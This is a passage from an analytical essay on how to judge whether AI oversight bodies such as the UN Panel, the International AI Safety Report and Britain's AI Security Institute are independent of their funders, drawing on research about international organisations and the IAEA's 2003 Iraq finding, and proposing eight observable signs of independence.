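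Actual autonomy went with better performance, and formal autonomy did not. In Lall's main analysis, an increase of one standard deviation in actual autonomy corresponded to a rise from the median performance rating to the 74th percentile. The same increase in formal autonomy corresponded to a rise to only the 52nd. The two kinds of autonomy were themselves almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. (In the 2017 data it was 0.35, which was still too weak to be statistically significant.)

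States gave two food agencies in Rome, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme, considerable autonomy on paper, but the World Food Programme has more of it in practice. At the FAO, committees of government delegates propose the main policies, and members nearly always decide by consensus, even though the constitution provides for votes. "The rules say one thing, but member states do something else," an FAO official told Lall. World Food Programme staff write their own plans and budget. During the Cold War, they pushed through projects in Cuba and Vietnam despite informal opposition from the United States, their largest donor.

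Formal rules may matter more for national bodies, because domestic courts can enforce them. In 30 OECD countries, competition authorities with more formal independence did better work. But governments can get around such rules. In 16 West European democracies, party politics played a larger part in appointments to regulators with more legal independence.

### Does autonomy cause good performance?

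Governments might give an organisation more freedom because it performs well. In the 2017 article, Lall addressed this possibility by using the technical complexity of an organisation's work, which should make its officials harder to control without directly improving its results. He warns that the data cannot confirm that complexity has no such direct effect. In the book, he jointly estimated the effects of autonomy and performance on each other. Autonomy still had a large effect on performance, while the evidence for the reverse effect was less consistent, with statistically significant results in only eight of 21 models.

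Lall acknowledges that neither approach can fully establish causation. An institution's job could also explain part of the pattern. Institutions that run field operations tended to have more actual autonomy than those that help states reach agreements, and donors can probably see the results of a food delivery more easily than the results of a negotiation. Lall's checks included controls for the subject an institution works on, but the two food agencies show that institutions in the same field can have very different jobs.

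The findings may not apply to AI oversight for two further reasons. First, most of the institutions work on development, health or humanitarian aid, and the IAEA, ICAO, the OPCW and the IPCC are not among them. Second, the institutions that monitored whether states complied with policies, about a quarter of the total, tended to have less actual autonomy, although the difference was not statistically significant once Lall controlled for other factors. He had expected them to have less autonomy because states can easily observe such work.

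Second, the score measures only autonomy from states. An AI body that raised all its contributions from developers would get a full point for non-government funding, even though that funding should worry everyone who relies on its findings. Anyone using the score for AI would first have to change it so that developers' money counts against the body.

### A finding that the most powerful backer did not want

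A body's response to pressure over a particular finding is better evidence of its independence than its officials' answers to a survey. Suppose an independent body would publish 80% of the findings its main backer dislikes, and a captured body only 5%. An observer who initially thought the body equally likely to be independent or captured should be about 94% confident that it is independent after it publishes one such finding. The observer would learn almost nothing from a finding that the backer wanted, because both kinds of body would publish it.

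The IAEA faced such a test over Iraq in early 2003. The United States paid about a quarter of the agency's regular budget and was preparing for war. In August 2002, Vice President Dick Cheney had said that Saddam Hussein had resumed his efforts to acquire nuclear weapons. American officials pointed to aluminium tubes that they thought Iraq wanted for enriching uranium, and to reports that it had tried to buy uranium in Africa.

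UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after four years away. The IAEA handled nuclear questions, and a separate commission under Hans Blix looked for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. On 27 January 2003, the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had so far found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. He asked for a few more months.

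On 7 March, after 218 inspections at 141 sites, he reported that there was still no evidence or plausible indication of a revived programme. Inspectors had found nothing to suggest that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything except rockets. The agency had also concluded, with help from outside experts, that documents describing a uranium deal between Iraq and Niger were not authentic.

Nine days later, Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong and that the agency had a record of missing what Iraq was doing. He had a point about the record, because inspectors had missed Iraqi nuclear work before 1991. The invasion began on 20 March. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States set up to search for the weapons, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The group found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart the programme.

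The agency lost influence because of its finding. The finding did not prevent the war, and the United States afterwards kept the agency's inspectors out of most of the search. Washington also opposed a third term for ElBaradei, and the *Washington Post* reported in December 2004 that American officials had listened to his telephone calls, hoping to find something to use against him. No rival candidate emerged, the United States dropped its objection, and the Board reappointed him in June 2005. That October, he and the agency shared the Nobel Peace Prize. The agency kept its American funding and gained a reputation that helped its later findings, though governments that disliked those findings still attacked them.

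Even the IAEA's work in Iraq before the 2003 war does not prove complete independence. France, Germany and Russia opposed the war, so the agency had powerful governments on its side as well as against it. ElBaradei, its head, also told the Security Council that more time for inspections would be an investment in peace, which a critic could fairly call a political judgement. Nobody could be sure in March 2003 that the agency was right, but observers could examine its reasons. For instance, it concluded that letters about a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq were not authentic, and one of them carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office years before its date.

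The finding in Iraq was unwelcome because it was reassuring. An AI body might therefore face its hardest test of independence when a powerful government wants an alarming report about a rival's model but the evaluators find little wrong with it.

### Eight signs to look for

Tests as dramatic as Iraq are rare, and an AI body could work for years without facing one. In the meantime, outsiders can look for smaller signs of whether it is independent.

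| Sign | Evidence for independence | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse findings about funders | The body criticises major funders as readily as others | Funders' faults appear late, in vague language or never |
| Published dissent | Members explain where they disagree and why | Reports on disputed subjects are always unanimous |
| Control of the agenda | Records show that the experts chose the topics, including unwelcome ones | A funder, government or secretariat adds or removes topics |
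| Refusals of access made public | The body publishes what it asked for and what it received | Outsiders first hear of a refusal from journalists |
| Staff movement | Staff wait before joining those they oversee, and the body reports where they go | Evaluators leave for a company they have just tested |
| Surprise checks | Staff choose some checks at random and at short notice | Those under examination schedule every check |
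| Corrections | A dated public list includes errors that had favoured powerful members | The body edits reports silently, or its corrections mostly help one side |
| Outside review | Someone else chooses the reviewers, and their full report is public | The body chooses the reviewers and publishes extracts |

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. Experts may be unanimous because the evidence is clear, and a body may report no refusals because nobody refused its requests. A body could also fake some signs of independence by criticising a minor donor or publishing a trivial dissent. Observers should therefore give most weight to conduct that harmed the body's own interests.

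Showing that a body favours its funders takes many findings. Suppose it reports serious faults in two of 20 models from countries that fund it and in eight of 20 from elsewhere. If the two groups were equally safe and the body judged them alike, a gap at least that large in the funders' favour would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. If it had tested only four models from each group, and found serious faults in none of the funders' and two of the others, chance would produce such a gap about 21% of the time. With so few frontier developers, a body may need several years of findings for a convincing comparison. Even then, it might have found fewer faults in the funders' models because they were safer.

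### The signs applied to three bodies

The table applies the signs to the UN Panel, the International AI Safety Report and AISI. AISI is a national body that answers to British ministers, but the table includes it because it tests models itself, which the other two do not. The marks for the Safety Report are for its interim edition of May 2024, and later editions may deserve different ones. "Unknown" means that the evidence cited is not enough to decide.

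| Sign | UN Panel | International AI Safety Report | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse findings about funders | Unknown. Tucker and colleagues, July 2026, list its donors but report no finding about them | Unknown. Pouget and colleagues, 2024, describe Britain's role but no finding about Britain | Unknown. Its coverage in ITPro, 2026, concerns companies' models, not its own government |
| Published dissent | Not met. Tucker and colleagues, July 2026: the report smooths over disagreement | Met. Pouget and colleagues, 2024: Ireland published an objection to the tone | Unknown. The 2026 coverage of its tests does not describe how staff record disagreement |
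| Control of the agenda | Unknown. United Nations, 2026: it may choose topics for briefs. Tucker and colleagues, July 2026: its method is unclear | Unknown. Pouget and colleagues, 2024: the chair controlled the text, but Britain set the rules | Not met. British government announcement, February 2025: ministers changed its name and focus |
| Refusals of access made public | Unknown. UN General Assembly, August 2025: it reviews existing research | Unknown. Pouget and colleagues, 2024: it used published sources | Met. ITPro, 2026: its director told a parliamentary committee about Mythos 5.1 |
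| Staff movement | Not met. Oweke, 2026: four members work for large technology companies | Unknown. Pouget and colleagues, 2024, do not trace the authors' later jobs | Unknown. The 2026 coverage of its access does not trace leavers' jobs |
| Surprise checks | Not met. UN General Assembly, August 2025: its mandate includes no inspections | Not met. Pouget and colleagues, 2024: it had no access to confidential data | Not met. ITPro, 2026: a developer could leave it out of testing |
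| Corrections | Unknown. Preliminary report, July 2026: the panel promised revisions, due in 2027 | Unknown. Pouget and colleagues, 2024, do not cover later corrections | Unknown. The 2026 coverage does not mention a list of corrections |
| Outside review | Not met. Preliminary report, July 2026: its account of the process mentions none before publication | Unknown. Pouget and colleagues, 2024: governments that took part commented on drafts | Unknown. ITPro, 2026: a parliamentary committee received evidence, but did not repeat its tests |

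The UN Panel's mark for funders could soon change. If OpenAI is one of the companies that Byline Times alleges the donors backed, the panel's critical brief on OpenAI's agents would count in the panel's favour, because it embarrassed a company with ties to the donors.

A check of the panel's independence should also cover its agenda. Tucker and colleagues note that its annual reports have to be ready for the Global Dialogue, whose dates the panel does not control. The resolution that created the panel also has the co-chairs update the UN General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views. Neither arrangement is improper, and governments may ask useful questions at those sessions. A list of the topics the panel considered before and after each session would show whether it drops subjects that governments dislike.

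In February 2025, the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. AISI therefore did not control its own agenda. An elected government is entitled to set priorities for a national institute, but other countries that rely on AISI should know that British ministers can remove a subject from its work.

### Why an overall score would mislead

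Adding up the marks would rank the three bodies partly by how little outsiders know about them, so a body could improve its rank by telling the public less. With one point for each sign met, half a point for each unknown and nothing for each sign not met, the Safety Report would score 4 out of 8, AISI 3.5 and the UN Panel 2. Three of the Safety Report's four points would come from unknowns, while the panel would come last partly because researchers and journalists have examined it closely.

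If unknowns scored zero instead, the Safety Report and AISI would each score 1, and the panel would score 0. A ranking that depends so much on an arbitrary choice should not determine which body receives money or powers.

Adding up the signs also gives each one the same weight. A body that meets seven of the eight but lets its largest funder block a report is less independent than its score suggests. Surprise checks matter a great deal for an inspector but very little for a panel that reviews published studies, so the panel should lose fewer points than AISI for having none.

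Formal rules can also give a body a higher score than its practice justifies. The resolution on the UN Panel encourages voluntary contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency", and someone scoring the rules would probably give the Panel credit for that. But Tucker and colleagues noted that the preliminary report named the donors without giving amounts or conditions.

The signs are more useful when readers check each one separately and start with those that matter most to their decision. A health ministry that wants to rely on AISI's test of a model should first ask what access AISI had and whether anyone has repeated the result. If it wants to use the UN Panel's assessment of the same risk, it should first look at which members disagreed, who employs them and who reviewed the draft.
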